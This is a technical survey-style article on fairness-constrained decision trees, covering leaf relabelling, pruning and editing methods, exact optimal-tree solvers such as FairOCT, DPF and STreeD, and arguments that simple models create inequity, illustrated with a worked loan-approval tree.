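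*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) notes that the 2010 method considers only statistical parity and assumes there are only two groups. The first restriction is easy to relax, since true positive rates are also sums over leaves. Assume again that both groups repay at the same rate within each leaf. Flipping L3 then narrows the difference in true positive rates from 31 points to about 3, but group A's false positive rate goes from 20 points above group B's to 10 points below it. Equalised odds would therefore need two constraints, and this small tree may have no good labelling that satisfies both.

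The approach has also spread to another goal. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) flips rejecting leaves so that enough people have a feasible way to change an unfavourable decision. One newly accepting leaf may help people in several other leaves, so the effects overlap and no longer add up. The task becomes a weighted partial cover problem, for which a greedy method has a guaranteed level of performance. The analysis also gives a safety margin, since flips chosen on old cases have to work for new ones. To meet a target with probability 1 − α, the learner aims below it by

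√((m · ln 2 − ln α) / 2N)

where m is the number of rejecting leaves and N the number of cases. With two rejecting leaves, 200 cases and α = 0.05, the margin is about 10 percentage points. The formula applies to the share of people without recourse, but a parity gap measured on 100 people per group is no more certain.

### Three tests on the same data

Later studies have not always reproduced the good result that Kamiran and colleagues got on Adult. In *FairUDT*, Zahid, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran the 2010 method on the same dataset and got a gap of 8 points with 82% accuracy, compared with 17 points and 84% for an ordinary tree. In *Fairness-Guided Pruning of Decision Trees*, Bagriacik and Otero (2025) set a target gap of 1 point. Their relabelled tree favoured women by 6.8 points and was 73.0% accurate, while an ordinary pruned tree favoured men by 17.7 points and was 85.7% accurate.

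Differences in the trees and in the implementation probably explain much of this. An overshoot like the last one can happen when the procedure checks only whether the gap in favour of men is below the target, because flipping a large leaf last may push the gap well past zero. Limiting the gap in both directions would prevent this, at least on the training data.

Kamiran and colleagues got better results from relabelling when they had grown the tree with the additive splitting score, which favours leaves dominated by one group. Suppose a further split of L3 could separate its 40 members of group B from its 10 members of group A, and 40% of each repay. Accepting only the 40 would reduce the gap by 40 points for 8 extra errors, or 5 points per error instead of 3. But the bank would then be deciding who gets a loan using a split that effectively tests for group membership.

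### The people in a relabelled leaf

In an ordinary tree, a loan officer can justify a decision by saying that most past applicants with the same answers repaid, or that most defaulted. This explanation no longer works for leaves that have been relabelled. Of the 50 applicants in L3, 20 repay and 30 default. Once the bank flips the leaf, it lends to all 50 and expects most of them to default. It does so because the leaf contains 40 members of group B and 10 of group A, not because of anything about an individual applicant, and the members of A get loans too.

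This tree allows a simpler justification. The repayment rates are 83% in L1, 60% in L2, 40% in L3 and 20% in L4, so flipping L3 has the same effect as lowering the required rate from 50% to 40% for everybody. That isn't true in general. If the tree had another rejecting leaf with a repayment rate of 45% and equal shares of both groups, flipping it would not affect the gap, so the procedure would not flip it. The bank would then reject those applicants while accepting applicants in L3, who repay less often.

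Flipping L2 reaches a gap of 20 points with the fewest added errors, but it raises a different objection. It takes loans away from 20 members of group A and 10 members of group B, and 18 of these 30 people would have repaid. Nobody in group B gains anything. The acceptance rates fall from 60% and 30% to 40% and 20%, so members of A are still twice as likely to get a loan. A bank that wants to help group B would have to rule out such flips, for example by allowing only changes from reject to accept, and tolerate the 10 errors added by flipping L3.

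How much it matters to lose the majority rule depends on whether the labels can be trusted, as does the choice of fairness criterion. Overriding a prejudiced employer's past choices may correct an injustice, but extra loan defaults harm the bank and often the borrowers too.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Leaf relabelling treats everyone in a leaf alike. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proposed an alternative that leaves the model's scores unchanged and gives each group its own threshold, sometimes choosing randomly between two thresholds. This requires knowing an applicant's group when making each decision, whereas relabelling requires that information only when choosing which leaves to relabel.

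With the extra information, the bank makes fewer errors. Suppose it accepts both groups in L1 and L2, and also accepts 30 of the 40 members of group B in L3, chosen at random. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 60%. If 40% of those 30 people repay, the bank makes 6 extra errors, compared with 10 if it flips the whole leaf, and its accuracy is 70% instead of 68%.

The drawback is that two applicants with identical answers can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. This is legally risky in lending because, as Kamiran and colleagues point out, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by race or sex, among other characteristics. Relabelling avoids explicit unequal treatment, but a court might still ask why the bank chose L3, and part of the reason would be that leaf's group composition.

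Another method of this kind changes only low-confidence predictions. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) describes a critical region in which the model's confidence is below a threshold θ. In that region, everyone from the disadvantaged group gets the favourable prediction, and everyone from the other group gets the unfavourable one. The method suits models with finely graded scores better than small trees. In the worked tree, L2 and L3 both have a confidence of 60%, so no predictions change until θ exceeds 0.6. Both leaves then enter the region at once, and acceptance rates become 40% for group A and 70% for group B, which reverses the 30-point gap without narrowing it.

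### Flipping leaves in a forest

A random forest has many trees, so flipping one leaf's label changes a decision only if the vote is close. *EiFFFeL* (Abebe, Lucchese and Orlando, 2022) extends leaf relabelling to forests. Its algorithm repeatedly picks the tree with the largest parity gap and scores its leaves with the ratio from 2010. It stops when the forest's gap is below a limit, when accuracy has dropped too far, or when no candidates remain. The leaf-based version flips only the best-scoring leaf before checking again, while the tree-based version flips every leaf in the tree whose flip would reduce the gap.

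The table gives their results for a target of 1 point and no limit on the loss of accuracy. The groups are men and women for Adult, people over and under 25 for the bank marketing data, and African-American and other defendants for COMPAS.

| Dataset | Original forest: gap, accuracy | Leaf-based: gap, accuracy | Tree-based: gap, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20 points, 85% | 0 points, 81% | 1 point, 81% |
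| Bank marketing | 18 points, 82% | 3 points, 72% | 1 point, 75% |
| COMPAS | 30 points, 69% | 4 points, 64% | 1 point, 44% |

The first reductions in the gap lower accuracy the least, as one would expect if the best flips are made first. On the Adult dataset, leaf-based flipping reduced the gap from 20 points to 8 and lowered accuracy by one point. Removing the remaining 8 points lowered accuracy by another three.

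An accuracy of 44% on COMPAS is worse than predicting the more common outcome for every defendant. The worked tree suggests how this can happen. Flipping any one of L1, L2 and L3 reduces the gap, so tree-based flipping would flip all three at once. This produces a 30-point gap in favour of group B and an accuracy of at most 45%. Other trees in a forest can reduce the effect of such a mistake, but the algorithm may repeat it in them.

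Abebe and colleagues also tried relabelling forests grown with the additive splitting score. On COMPAS, this raised the accuracy of tree-based flipping from 62% to 68% at a gap of 9 points, but with leaf-based flipping the gap never fell below 23 points. They concluded that it is better on average to avoid fairness-aware splits and relabel an ordinary forest, which contradicts the advice from 2010. Their explanation is that unconstrained learning produces a richer set of trees to choose from.

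They compared their method with a post-processing method that aims for equal error rates, but left it out of their graphs, saying its results were always worse. But by their own figures, it reduced the gap on the bank data from 18 points to 4 without any loss of accuracy, while leaf-based flipping had 74% accuracy at the same gap. It did leave large gaps on Adult and COMPAS, of 13 and 25 points.

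### Relabelling records instead of leaves

Zahid and colleagues, including Kamiran himself, argue that the 2010 method measures the wrong thing. Suppose a leaf has equal shares of both groups, and every member of A has a favourable label and every member of B an unfavourable one. The old measure gives this leaf a score of zero, although people with similar features have had opposite outcomes. The criticism is fair if the labels record human decisions. But zero is correct as a measure of the tree's own predictions, because the tree predicts the same label for everyone in the leaf.

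FairUDT borrows from uplift modelling, a marketing technique that estimates the effect of a campaign by comparing customers who received it with customers who did not. It treats the favoured group as if it had received the campaign and grows a tree with splits that highlight differences in outcomes between the groups. In each leaf where the difference exceeds a threshold, it changes the labels of randomly chosen training records until the two groups have the same rate of favourable labels. If most people in the leaf have a favourable label, it changes unfavourable labels to favourable ones in the disadvantaged group. Otherwise, it changes favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the favoured group.

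Suppose that 16 of the 20 members of A in L2 had favourable labels, but only 2 of the 10 members of B did. FairUDT would change six of B's unfavourable labels, so that 80% of each group had favourable ones. This could be a plausible correction if the labels were past hiring decisions, but if they showed whether people had repaid loans, it would mean recording that six people repaid when they did not.

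The bank then trains a new model, of any kind, on the corrected data instead of keeping its existing tree. With logistic regression, the gap on COMPAS fell from 17 points to zero and accuracy from 67% to 65%. On German Credit, the gap fell from 10 points to 3 while accuracy stayed at 76%. On Adult, a decision tree trained on the corrected records did about as well as the 2010 method, with a gap of 8 or 9 points (two tables in the article differ slightly). The tree that finds the biased records has 3,813 nodes for Adult, although it is also supposed to be readable.

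### Pruning, repair and changes to the tests

Flipping leaves does nothing to simplify a large tree. Bagriacik and Otero therefore build fairness into pruning, which replaces a subtree with a single leaf or with its most common branch. They compare three rules:

- Fair-Only prunes if the replacement has a smaller gap between the groups.
- FairXError multiplies the gap by the estimated error rate and prunes if the product falls.
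- Fair&Error prunes only if the gap shrinks and the estimated error rate does not rise.

A user can also require the gap, or the product, to fall by at least 50% or 80%. The tests covered 19 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute from 11 datasets. Fair-Only with the 80% requirement had the best average rank for the parity gap and ranked slightly better than relabelling on accuracy. Fair&Error without a minimum reduction ranked best on accuracy but did no better on fairness than ordinary pruning.

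Without a minimum reduction, the first two rules often cut the tree down to a single leaf, as some split-level methods also do. Bagriacik and Otero gave these degenerate trees the worst rank, a sensible precaution that many comparisons lack. On Adult, even the 80% version of Fair-Only had an accuracy of 80.3% and a gap of 2.9 points, the same figures as the tiny FFTree model that rejected nearly everyone. In the worked tree, replacing either lower subtree with a leaf changes no decision, and replacing the whole tree with one leaf removes the gap but reduces accuracy to 50%.

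Other methods search more widely. Bagriacik and Otero describe an approach from software repair that treats unfairness as a defect. It randomly changes a finished model, by pruning if the model is a tree, and looks for versions that are both fairer and more accurate. They object to the amount of computation needed for 2,500 iterations over 30 independent runs.

Fairness-Aware Decision Tree Editing (FADE), by Kanamori and Arimura, instead uses mixed-integer linear optimisation, a general technique for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices and numerical values, to find the edited tree that is closest to the original while keeping the parity gap within a set limit. The edits can change the thresholds in the tests. Suppose the root of the worked tree tests income, and a slightly lower threshold would send 4 more members of group A and 20 more of group B to the left, where both leaves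 accept. If half of these 24 people repay, accuracy stays at 73% and the gap falls from 30 points to 14. No set of flips can achieve this, because relabelling cannot move anyone to a different leaf.

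## The case for constraining the whole tree at once

FADE looks for the fair tree closest to one the bank already has. A bank that doesn't need to stay close to its old tree can instead search all trees of a given size and take the most accurate one whose parity gap is within the limit. The argument for this is that the gap depends on all the predictions together, since an imbalance in one branch can cancel an imbalance in another. So whether a test is a good choice on the right side of the tree depends on which applicants the left side accepts.

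In the worked tree, suppose the bank has a second possible test for the 110 applicants to the right of the root. This test puts 38 people, 4 from group A and 34 from group B, into one leaf and the other 72 into another. Of the 38, 16 repay and 22 default. The test's information gain is 0.030 bits, so an ordinary learner chooses the original test, which has 0.035. Closing the gap by flipping L3 then adds 10 errors. With the second test, the bank could close the gap by accepting the leaf of 38 people, which adds only 6 errors, and accuracy would be 70% instead of 68%. A learner that chooses tests and labels together will find this tree. A learner using the additive splitting score from 2010 would also find it, but that score favours tests like this one even when the rest of the tree needs no correcting.

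A complete search also proves that no other tree of that size makes fewer errors on the training data while staying within the limit. After relabelling, the bank doesn't know whether a different tree would have lost less accuracy.

The obstacle is the number of possible trees. Size here usually means depth, the largest number of tests any applicant faces. The worked tree has depth 2. A full tree of depth 4 has 15 splits and 16 leaves. With 17 yes-or-no features, as in one common version of the Adult data, there are 17¹⁵ · 2¹⁶, or about 2 × 10²³, ways to choose a feature for each split and one of two labels for each leaf.

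### The tree as an integer program

The first exact methods used mixed-integer optimisation, the technique that FADE also uses. A general-purpose solver chooses values for a list of variables so as to maximise a linear formula under linear constraints. Jo and colleagues do this for fair trees in a method called FairOCT. The user fixes a maximum depth, and the program then has these parts:

1. **Splits.** A variable for each node and feature equals 1 if the node tests that feature. Each node tests exactly one feature, unless it or a node above it already makes a prediction.
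2. **Routing.** A variable for each applicant and branch equals 1 if the applicant takes that branch. Anyone who enters a node must leave it, and can go right only if the node tests a feature that the applicant has.
3. **Labels.** A variable for each leaf and outcome equals 1 if the leaf predicts that outcome. Applicants leave the tree through an "accept" or a "reject" exit, and only the exit that matches their leaf's label is open.
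4. **Objective.** The solver maximises the number of applicants who leave through the exit that matches their true outcome.

Fairness takes one more constraint. Let aᵢ be 1 if applicant i leaves through the accept exit, and let N_A and N_B be the sizes of the groups. The parity gap is at most δ if

−δ ≤ (1/N_A) · Σ aᵢ over group A − (1/N_B) · Σ aᵢ over group B ≤ δ

The group sizes are known in advance, so the expression is linear in the variables. For equal opportunity, the sums and group sizes cover only the people who repay. With more than two groups, the program needs one such constraint for each pair, so the four racial groups that Jo and colleagues distinguish in COMPAS require six.

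The solver proves that a tree is optimal using branch-and-bound, a procedure that *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes for decision trees. It divides the possible trees into subsets, for example those with income at the root and those without. For each subset, it computes an upper bound on the accuracy of any tree in it, typically by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. If the best tree so far classifies 146 applicants correctly and the bound for a subset is 145, the solver can discard that subset. When no subsets remain, the best tree found is optimal. If time runs out first, the solver returns the best tree so far without proof that it is optimal, but any tree it returns still meets the fairness limit on the training data.

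This takes a lot of computation because of the routing variables. At depth 2, FairOCT needs 21 per applicant, or 4,200 for the worked example. It would need about 475,000 for a training set of 22,621 people, which is three-quarters of the Adult data that Jo and colleagues used.

### From a penalty to a limit

Verwer and Zhang published the first such model for fair trees in 2017. It includes fairness in the objective as a soft constraint, which the solver may violate by accepting a penalty. According to van der Linden and colleagues, the 2017 program found a fair tree of depth 3 for 1,000 cases in 15 minutes when it started from an ordinary greedy tree, but Verwer and Zhang did not report a proof of optimality within that time.

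Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making*, also used a penalty. Their solver minimises

error + λ · discrimination

where the user chooses the weight λ. The framework also covers trees that predict numbers, such as crime rates, and trees whose tests combine several features.

A penalty can miss the best labelling within a given limit on the gap, as the worked tree shows. If the splits stay as they are, three labellings are worth considering: 54 errors with a gap of 30 points, 60 errors with 20 points, and 64 errors with no gap. The solver picks the first if λ is below one-third of an error per point and the last if λ is above it. It never picks the second, whatever the value of λ, although that is the best labelling for a bank that may have a gap of at most 20 points. The solver does pick it if the gap is instead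 limited to δ = 0.2.

Aghaei and colleagues measured discrimination by comparing people with similar features, not by the parity gap. Their trees had less discrimination on average than those of the competing methods, and higher accuracy. Average solving times were between 4.4 and 5.1 hours on three datasets, although each training sample had only 1,000 to 5,000 cases. The limit was five hours, so many runs probably ended without proving that the tree was optimal. The 2010 method took about a minute or less. Aghaei and colleagues argue that training is rarely urgent and that the solver usually finds a nearly optimal tree early on. That is reasonable for a bank that retrains once a year, but relying on an early tree means giving up the proof of optimality, which was the main advantage over a heuristic.

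A more serious objection, raised by Ranzato, Urban and Zanella in 2021 and reported by van der Linden and colleagues, is that these trees are often not much more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction. This is plausible because Aghaei and colleagues raised λ in steps of 0.1 until discrimination on the training data fell below 0.01%, a test that a constant classifier always passes. The 2019 trees are also shallow, which makes the problem worse. Quintanilla and Van Horebeek think the small depth severely limits what the trees can predict.

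Jo and colleagues, who include two of the 2019 authors, cite Ranzato's team for its work on individual fairness but do not answer the objection. Their results suggest that it is partly right. On COMPAS, FairOCT's trees had accuracies from 55% to 68%, with gaps from 0 to 25 points. Predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would be about as accurate as the least accurate of these trees and clearly less accurate than the best. Some datasets also leave any small tree little room to improve on a constant classifier. Van der Linden and colleagues excluded two from their tests because the best tree of depth 3 was almost constant.

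FairOCT replaced the penalty with the limit δ and was at least ten times faster than the 2019 model, which uses large constants to switch constraints on and off. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, explain that FairOCT's formulation gives the solver tighter bounds because it avoids these constants.

FairOCT is still slow. With a limit of three hours per tree, the average time at depth 2 was 50 minutes for COMPAS, 1.8 hours for German Credit and 2.3 hours for Adult, even though Jo and colleagues trained on only 2,700 people from Adult. At depth 3, nearly every run reached the time limit, so although the trees are fair on the training data, most are not proven optimal. They did no better than the trees of depth 2, which Jo and colleagues attribute mainly to the unfinished searches.

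### Solving the tree in parts

Without a fairness constraint, dynamic programming is much faster than integer programming. Dynamic programming solves small parts of a problem once, stores the answers and combines them. Once the root test is fixed, the best left subtree doesn't depend on the right one, so an algorithm can find the two separately. A limit on the parity gap removes this independence. A left subtree that favours group A may break the limit when combined with one right subtree but be part of the best tree when combined with another.

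DPF, which van der Linden and colleagues introduced in 2022, deals with this by keeping several candidates for each part of the tree and recording each candidate's number of errors and partial imbalance. A leaf has at most two candidates, one per label. Accepting L1 in the worked tree gives 10 errors and an imbalance of +20 points, while rejecting it gives 50 errors and an imbalance of 0.

At a split, DPF adds every candidate from the left to every candidate from the right. If the splits of the worked tree are fixed, the two sides have these candidates:

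| Side | Accepted leaves | Errors | Imbalance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | L1, L2 | 22 | +30 |
| Left | L1 | 28 | +20 |
| Left | L2 | 62 | +10 |
| Left | none | 68 | 0 |
| Right | none | 32 | 0 |
| Right | L3 | 42 | −30 |

No candidate for the right side accepts L4, because accepting it adds 36 errors without changing the imbalance. Combining the candidates from the two sides gives eight complete trees, including the three labellings from the comparison with the penalty. Those three are the Pareto front for these splits, since each of the other five has more errors than the tree with no gap. The full algorithm repeats this for every feature at every node. It also stores its results for reuse, because the applicants who pass a test on income and then one on age are the same set as those who pass the tests in the other order.

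The list of candidates would soon become too long, so DPF calculates how much the rest of the tree could still change the gap. Suppose a subtree has an imbalance of +30 points and the rest can contribute between −10 and +5. The final gap will then be between 20 and 35 points, so if the limit is 1 point, DPF can discard the subtree without building the rest. It also discards candidate A if candidate B has no more errors and B's largest possible final gap is no larger than A's smallest.

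The bounds are loose at first. Before DPF has examined the right side of the worked tree, they must cover both extremes, from accepting all of that side's members of B and none of A (−70 points) to the reverse (+40). Once DPF has the candidates in the table, the range shrinks to between −30 and 0. DPF discards only candidates that cannot be part of an optimal tree, so the result is still exact.

Van der Linden and colleagues compared DPF with FairOCT on twelve datasets, allowing a gap of at most 1 point and one hour per run. DPF solved trees of depth 2 within a second on all twelve.

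| Dataset | Cases | Features | FairOCT, depth 2 | DPF, depth 3 | DPF, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | 17 | over 1 h | under 1 s | 1,012 s |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 46 | over 1 h | 2 s | over 1 h |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 97 | over 1 h | 4 s | 1,261 s |
| COMPAS, any offence | 6,172 | 9 | over 1 h | under 1 s | 9 s |
| COMPAS, violent offences | 4,020 | 9 | 1,594 s | under 1 s | under 1 s |
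| Dutch census | 60,420 | 58 | over 1 h | 5 s | over 1 h |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 69 | over 1 h | 2 s | 741 s |
| KDD census income | 284,556 | 117 | out of memory | 32 s | over 1 h |
| OULAD (online students) | 21,562 | 45 | over 1 h | 3 s | over 1 h |
| Ricci (firefighters) | 118 | 4 | under 1 s | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Students, mathematics | 395 | 55 | 284 s | under 1 s | 24 s |
| Students, Portuguese | 649 | 55 | 866 s | under 1 s | 32 s |

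DPF's runtime grows exponentially with the number of features, but once a dataset reaches a certain size, extra cases hardly slow it down because they create few new combinations of errors and imbalance. At depth 4, removing the bounds reduced the number of datasets DPF solved from eight to four and increased its runtime on COMPAS from nine seconds to more than an hour.

DPF can also return the whole Pareto front, so the bank can see how much accuracy it would lose with each reduction in the gap before it chooses a limit. For COMPAS at depth 2, the front has 29 trees and took about 0.1 seconds to compute. At depth 4, it took 28 minutes for COMPAS, and DPF did not finish within an hour for Adult.

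### Other constraints and other models

DPF was designed for statistical parity. A more general framework, STreeD, came from van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović (2023), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming*. They prove that an algorithm can solve subtrees separately exactly when a task meets three conditions:

- The cost of a test or label depends only on the applicants who reach that node and on the tests above it.
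- Replacing one part of a tree with a better part always improves the whole.
- If part of a tree violates a constraint, nothing elsewhere in the tree can repair it.

The parity gap fails the third condition, because a later leaf can cancel an earlier imbalance. STreeD gets around this with two running totals, neither of which may exceed 1 + δ:

- share of A accepted + share of B rejected
- share of B accepted + share of A rejected

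The share of B rejected is 1 minus the share of B accepted, so the first total is always 1 plus the gap in favour of A. The second is 1 plus the gap in favour of B. Each leaf can only add to these totals, so adding more leaves cannot lower a total that is already too high. In the worked tree, accepting L1 and L2 adds 0.40 and 0.20 to the first total, and rejecting L3 and L4 adds 0.40 and 0.30. The sum is 1.30, which matches the 30-point gap. If the bank flips L3, that leaf adds 0.10 instead of 0.40, and the total falls to 1.

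The same method works for equal opportunity if the totals count only people who repay. STreeD was the first dynamic programming method to find optimal trees under that constraint. For statistical parity at depth 3, it solved all twelve datasets in about a minute or less. It was usually slower than DPF; on German Credit it took 62 seconds and DPF took 2. With ten minutes per run, the 2019 model solved only the tiny Ricci dataset, and FairOCT solved that and one of the student datasets at depth 2.

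*Individually fair optimal decision trees* (Kindynis, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, extends STreeD to individual fairness. It requires that at least a given share of all pairs of similar people receive the same prediction. The printed definition of similarity covers only pairs with identical features, whom any tree treats alike, but it was presumably meant to allow one difference. A test can send two similar people into different branches, so the algorithm has to store each subtree's predictions for people whose similar counterparts are in other subtrees. It also tracks the shares of pairs already treated alike and already treated differently, which give a lower and an upper bound on the final share treated alike.

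Kindynis tested this only on synthetic data, usually with 150 cases, 20 features and 50 similar pairs. At depth 2, the algorithm took milliseconds in most tests. At depth 3, it finished within 15 minutes for fewer than 500 cases or up to about 65 pairs. Depth 4 was possible only with ten pairs or none. Real data with many similar people would therefore be much harder to handle than the number of cases suggests.

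To save time, some methods don't solve for the whole tree at once. Wang and colleagues (2022) build it one split at a time, but use an integer program to look ahead before choosing each feature. The STreeD paper reports that this scales better but does not guarantee an optimal tree.

Exact search also works for rule lists, which are chains of "if ... then" rules where the first matching rule decides. A rule list is in effect a tree with a leaf on one side of every split. Vidal and Ferry describe FairCORELS, which uses branch-and-bound to trace the trade-off between accuracy and fairness for rule lists. It extends CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best order for ready-made rules. CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of cases, but only a small number of features.

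### Current limits on size

For fair trees, these limits seem to have moved little since 2023. In their July 2026 survey of the field, Vidal and Ferry still used the 2019 model, DPF and FairOCT as their main examples of optimal fair trees. Most of the recent progress they describe is in trees that optimise accuracy alone. One method from 2025 handles numerical features with many possible thresholds, and another, SPLIT, searches the upper levels exactly and fills in the lower ones greedily.

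Even without fairness constraints, scale remains a problem. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) attributes this to the NP-hardness of the task and adds that dynamic programming, if stopped early, may return an incomplete tree that is worse than a greedy one. Integer programs are more flexible, but *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) identifies the routing variables for each case and the large number of possible splits as obstacles to scaling.

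A bank can expect to find a provably optimal fair tree of depth 3 for tens or hundreds of thousands of applicants, if the data has at most about a hundred yes-or-no features. Whether depth 4 is feasible depends on the data. The published runtimes come from a single processor thread with 8 GB of memory, so a larger machine would do better, but on the Adult dataset, going from depth 3 to depth 4 increased the runtime more than a thousandfold.

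### What the proof covers

An optimal tree is only the best of the trees the algorithm searched. DPF, STreeD and FairOCT all work with yes-or-no features, so someone must first turn income into questions such as "above $30,000?". A threshold that nobody included may give a better tree. The proof of optimality also covers only one fairness criterion, so a tree with no parity gap can still fail equalised odds.

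More importantly, the proof concerns the training data. In the runtime comparison, DPF received each dataset in full, so those runs did not test it on new cases. Jo and colleagues did measure gaps on test data, and their method produced more trees with gaps near zero than the other methods did. But their graphs group the results by the gap on the test data, not by the limit set in training, so they do not show how far a typical tree exceeded its limit. Aghaei and colleagues report that, on test data from Adult, their index of discrimination was 0.32% for the fair tree and 0.7% for an ordinary one. If they chose λ for the fair tree by their usual rule, its index was below 0.01% in training, so the test result was more than thirty times the limit, though still small in absolute terms.

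Chance alone can produce much larger gaps. Suppose the bank flips L3, so that the tree accepts 70% of each group, and this is also true of the whole population. In a new sample of 100 people per group, the gap has a standard error of

√(0.7 · 0.3 / 100 + 0.7 · 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 points, so a gap of 10 points in either direction would not be surprising. Larger samples help, but slowly. A quarter of the COMPAS data is about 1,540 people. If they formed two equal groups and a perfectly fair tree accepted half of each, the measured gap would still exceed 1 point about 70% of the time.

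The search itself adds to the problem, because an algorithm that examines a huge number of trees may choose one that meets the limit only by luck. One remedy is a safety margin like the one for recourse in relabelled trees. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) uses such a margin to keep the gap in the population within the limit with high probability, though for other kinds of classifiers. For trees, a standard inequality gives a margin of

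√(ln(2T/α) / n)

where T is the number of trees the algorithm could have chosen, n is the number of people in each group and α is the accepted risk of failure. With nine features, 3,000 people per group and a risk of 5%, the margin is about 7 points at depth 2, 9 points at depth 3 and 13 points at depth 4. These are worst-case figures, and the real excess is usually smaller. But they mean that a bank that trains a tree of depth 3 with a limit of 1 point can guarantee only a gap of about 10 points among future applicants, and only if those applicants come from the same population as the old ones.

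## The argument that simple models are themselves a source of inequity

A proof that a fair tree is optimal compares it only with other trees of the same size, so it does not show what is lost by limiting the size. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue that a simple model picks weaker applicants and accepts fewer members of a disadvantaged group than a more complex model could. This challenges a common argument for decision trees, that a readable model makes decisions fairer because people can inspect it for bias.

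### Cells, efficiency and equity

In their model, each applicant has a list of yes-or-no features x and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. Productivity, f(x), stands for whatever the decision-maker is looking for, such as the probability of repaying a loan. Two applicants with the same features have the same productivity, whatever their group. D's disadvantage is that its members have good features less often. If μ(x, A) is the share of the population that belongs to A and has features x, the disadvantage condition is

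μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D) whenever f(x) > f(x′)

In other words, the better the features, the more members of A have them for each member of D who does.

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some features and leaves the others open, and its score is the average productivity of everyone in it. At least one cell must mix applicants of different productivity, since otherwise the rule would simplify nothing. The leaves of a decision tree are such cells. In the worked tree, L1 fixes the results of two tests and leaves the untested features open. Its score is its repayment rate, 83%.

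The decision-maker accepts applicants in order of score, up to a fixed share of all applicants called the admission rate, and chooses at random within the last cell. Efficiency is the average productivity of the accepted applicants, and equity is the share of those applicants who belong to D. One rule strictly improves on another if it is at least as good on both measures at every admission rate and better on both at some rate. A decision-maker who cares about efficiency, equity or any mixture of the two then has no reason to keep the other rule.

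### Every simple rule can be improved

The first theorem is that every simple rule can be strictly improved. Consider a leaf with 100 members of each group. Strong applicants have a productivity of 0.9 and weak ones 0.3, but the tree doesn't test the feature that separates them. Group A has 60 strong and 40 weak members, while D has 30 strong and 70 weak. The score of the leaf is

(90 · 0.9 + 110 · 0.3) / 200 = 0.57

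Now suppose the bank moves D's 30 strong applicants into their own cell. They have a score of 0.9 and the remaining 170 people have a score of 0.51, so the first 30 loans all go to strong members of D. The new rule is better on both measures at every admission rate below 100%. The table shows the results for 90 loans, along with two other ways of dividing the leaf.

| Rule | Average productivity | Share of loans to D | Acceptance rate, A | Acceptance rate, D |
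|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 0.57 | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| D's strong applicants separate | 0.64 | 61% | 35% | 55% |
| Strong and weak separate | 0.90 | 33% | 60% | 30% |
| A and D separate | 0.66 | 0% | 90% | 0% |

Using all the information about everyone is the most efficient option, but it reduces D's share of the loans to a third. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar example in which, at one admission rate, ranking people by true productivity is less equitable than using a simple rule. They concede that this seems to support the intuition that simple rules are fairer, but call it misleading because a different complex rule improves both efficiency and equity.

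The general proof also works by moving applicants between cells. If a cell contains both groups, moving a small fraction of its most productive members of D into their own cell raises them in the ranking, which increases both efficiency and equity. The fraction must be small so that the old cell keeps its place in the ranking despite losing some of its best applicants.

The proof is harder if the rule tests group membership and every mixed cell contains only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that, for some combination of features, members of A must then be in a higher-scoring cell than members of D. They imagine sorting D into the same cells as A. This doesn't change D's overall average, so for some features D's actual cell scores no higher than the imagined one. The imagined cell scores lower than A's cell, because A's has more people with the better features. (Cells with a single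 combination of features need a separate check.) The two groups' members with these features are equally productive, so they can move a few members of D up, a few members of A down, or some of each into a shared cell.

The proof involves moving only a small fraction of people, so it doesn't guarantee how large the improvement will be, and the gain could be too small for a bank to notice.

### An incentive to use group membership

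By the second theorem, if a rule ignores group membership, splitting each of its cells by group raises efficiency and lowers equity. In the example, A's half of the leaf has a score of 0.66 and D's half 0.48, so a bank that cares only about repayment would serve all of A first. If the bank knew which applicants were strong, it would gain nothing by asking about group, because strong applicants are worth 0.9 in either group. The proof relies on the disadvantage condition, which ensures that A has the higher average in any cell with applicants of different productivity.

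The same thing can happen in the worked tree, with B as the disadvantaged group. Suppose that 14 of the 20 members of A in L2 repay, but only 4 of the 10 members of B do. A bank that wants the most accurate decisions would accept everyone from A in L2 and reject everyone from B. This reduces the errors in L2 from 12 to 10 and widens the parity gap from 30 points to 40.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan see "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, as a real case of this. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks increased significantly where such policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers relied more on race when they could no longer see criminal records.

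Group membership can even be a better predictor than a feature that directly affects the outcome. In another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, an applicant is productive if they have at least two of three qualifications. Each member of A has each qualification with probability 90%, and each member of D with probability 10%. If an employer hires half the applicants and can check only one qualification, 91% of those hired will be productive. Hiring by group instead would raise this to 97%. A greedy tree learner that is free to test group membership would therefore test it at the root, although group membership doesn't help predict productivity once the qualifications are known.

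### What the improved rule requires

The improvement in the first theorem may depend on group membership. In the example with 90 loans, every strong member of D gets a loan, while a strong member of A has a 35% chance, the same as a weak member of D. A law against using the sensitive attribute could forbid this difference in treatment. No rule that ignores group could improve both measures in this example. Two-thirds of the strong applicants belong to A, so accepting more strong applicants means accepting fewer members of D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the groups may differ in something a decision-maker can lawfully consider, such as region or schooling. They add that lawmakers need to know the disadvantages of a prohibition.

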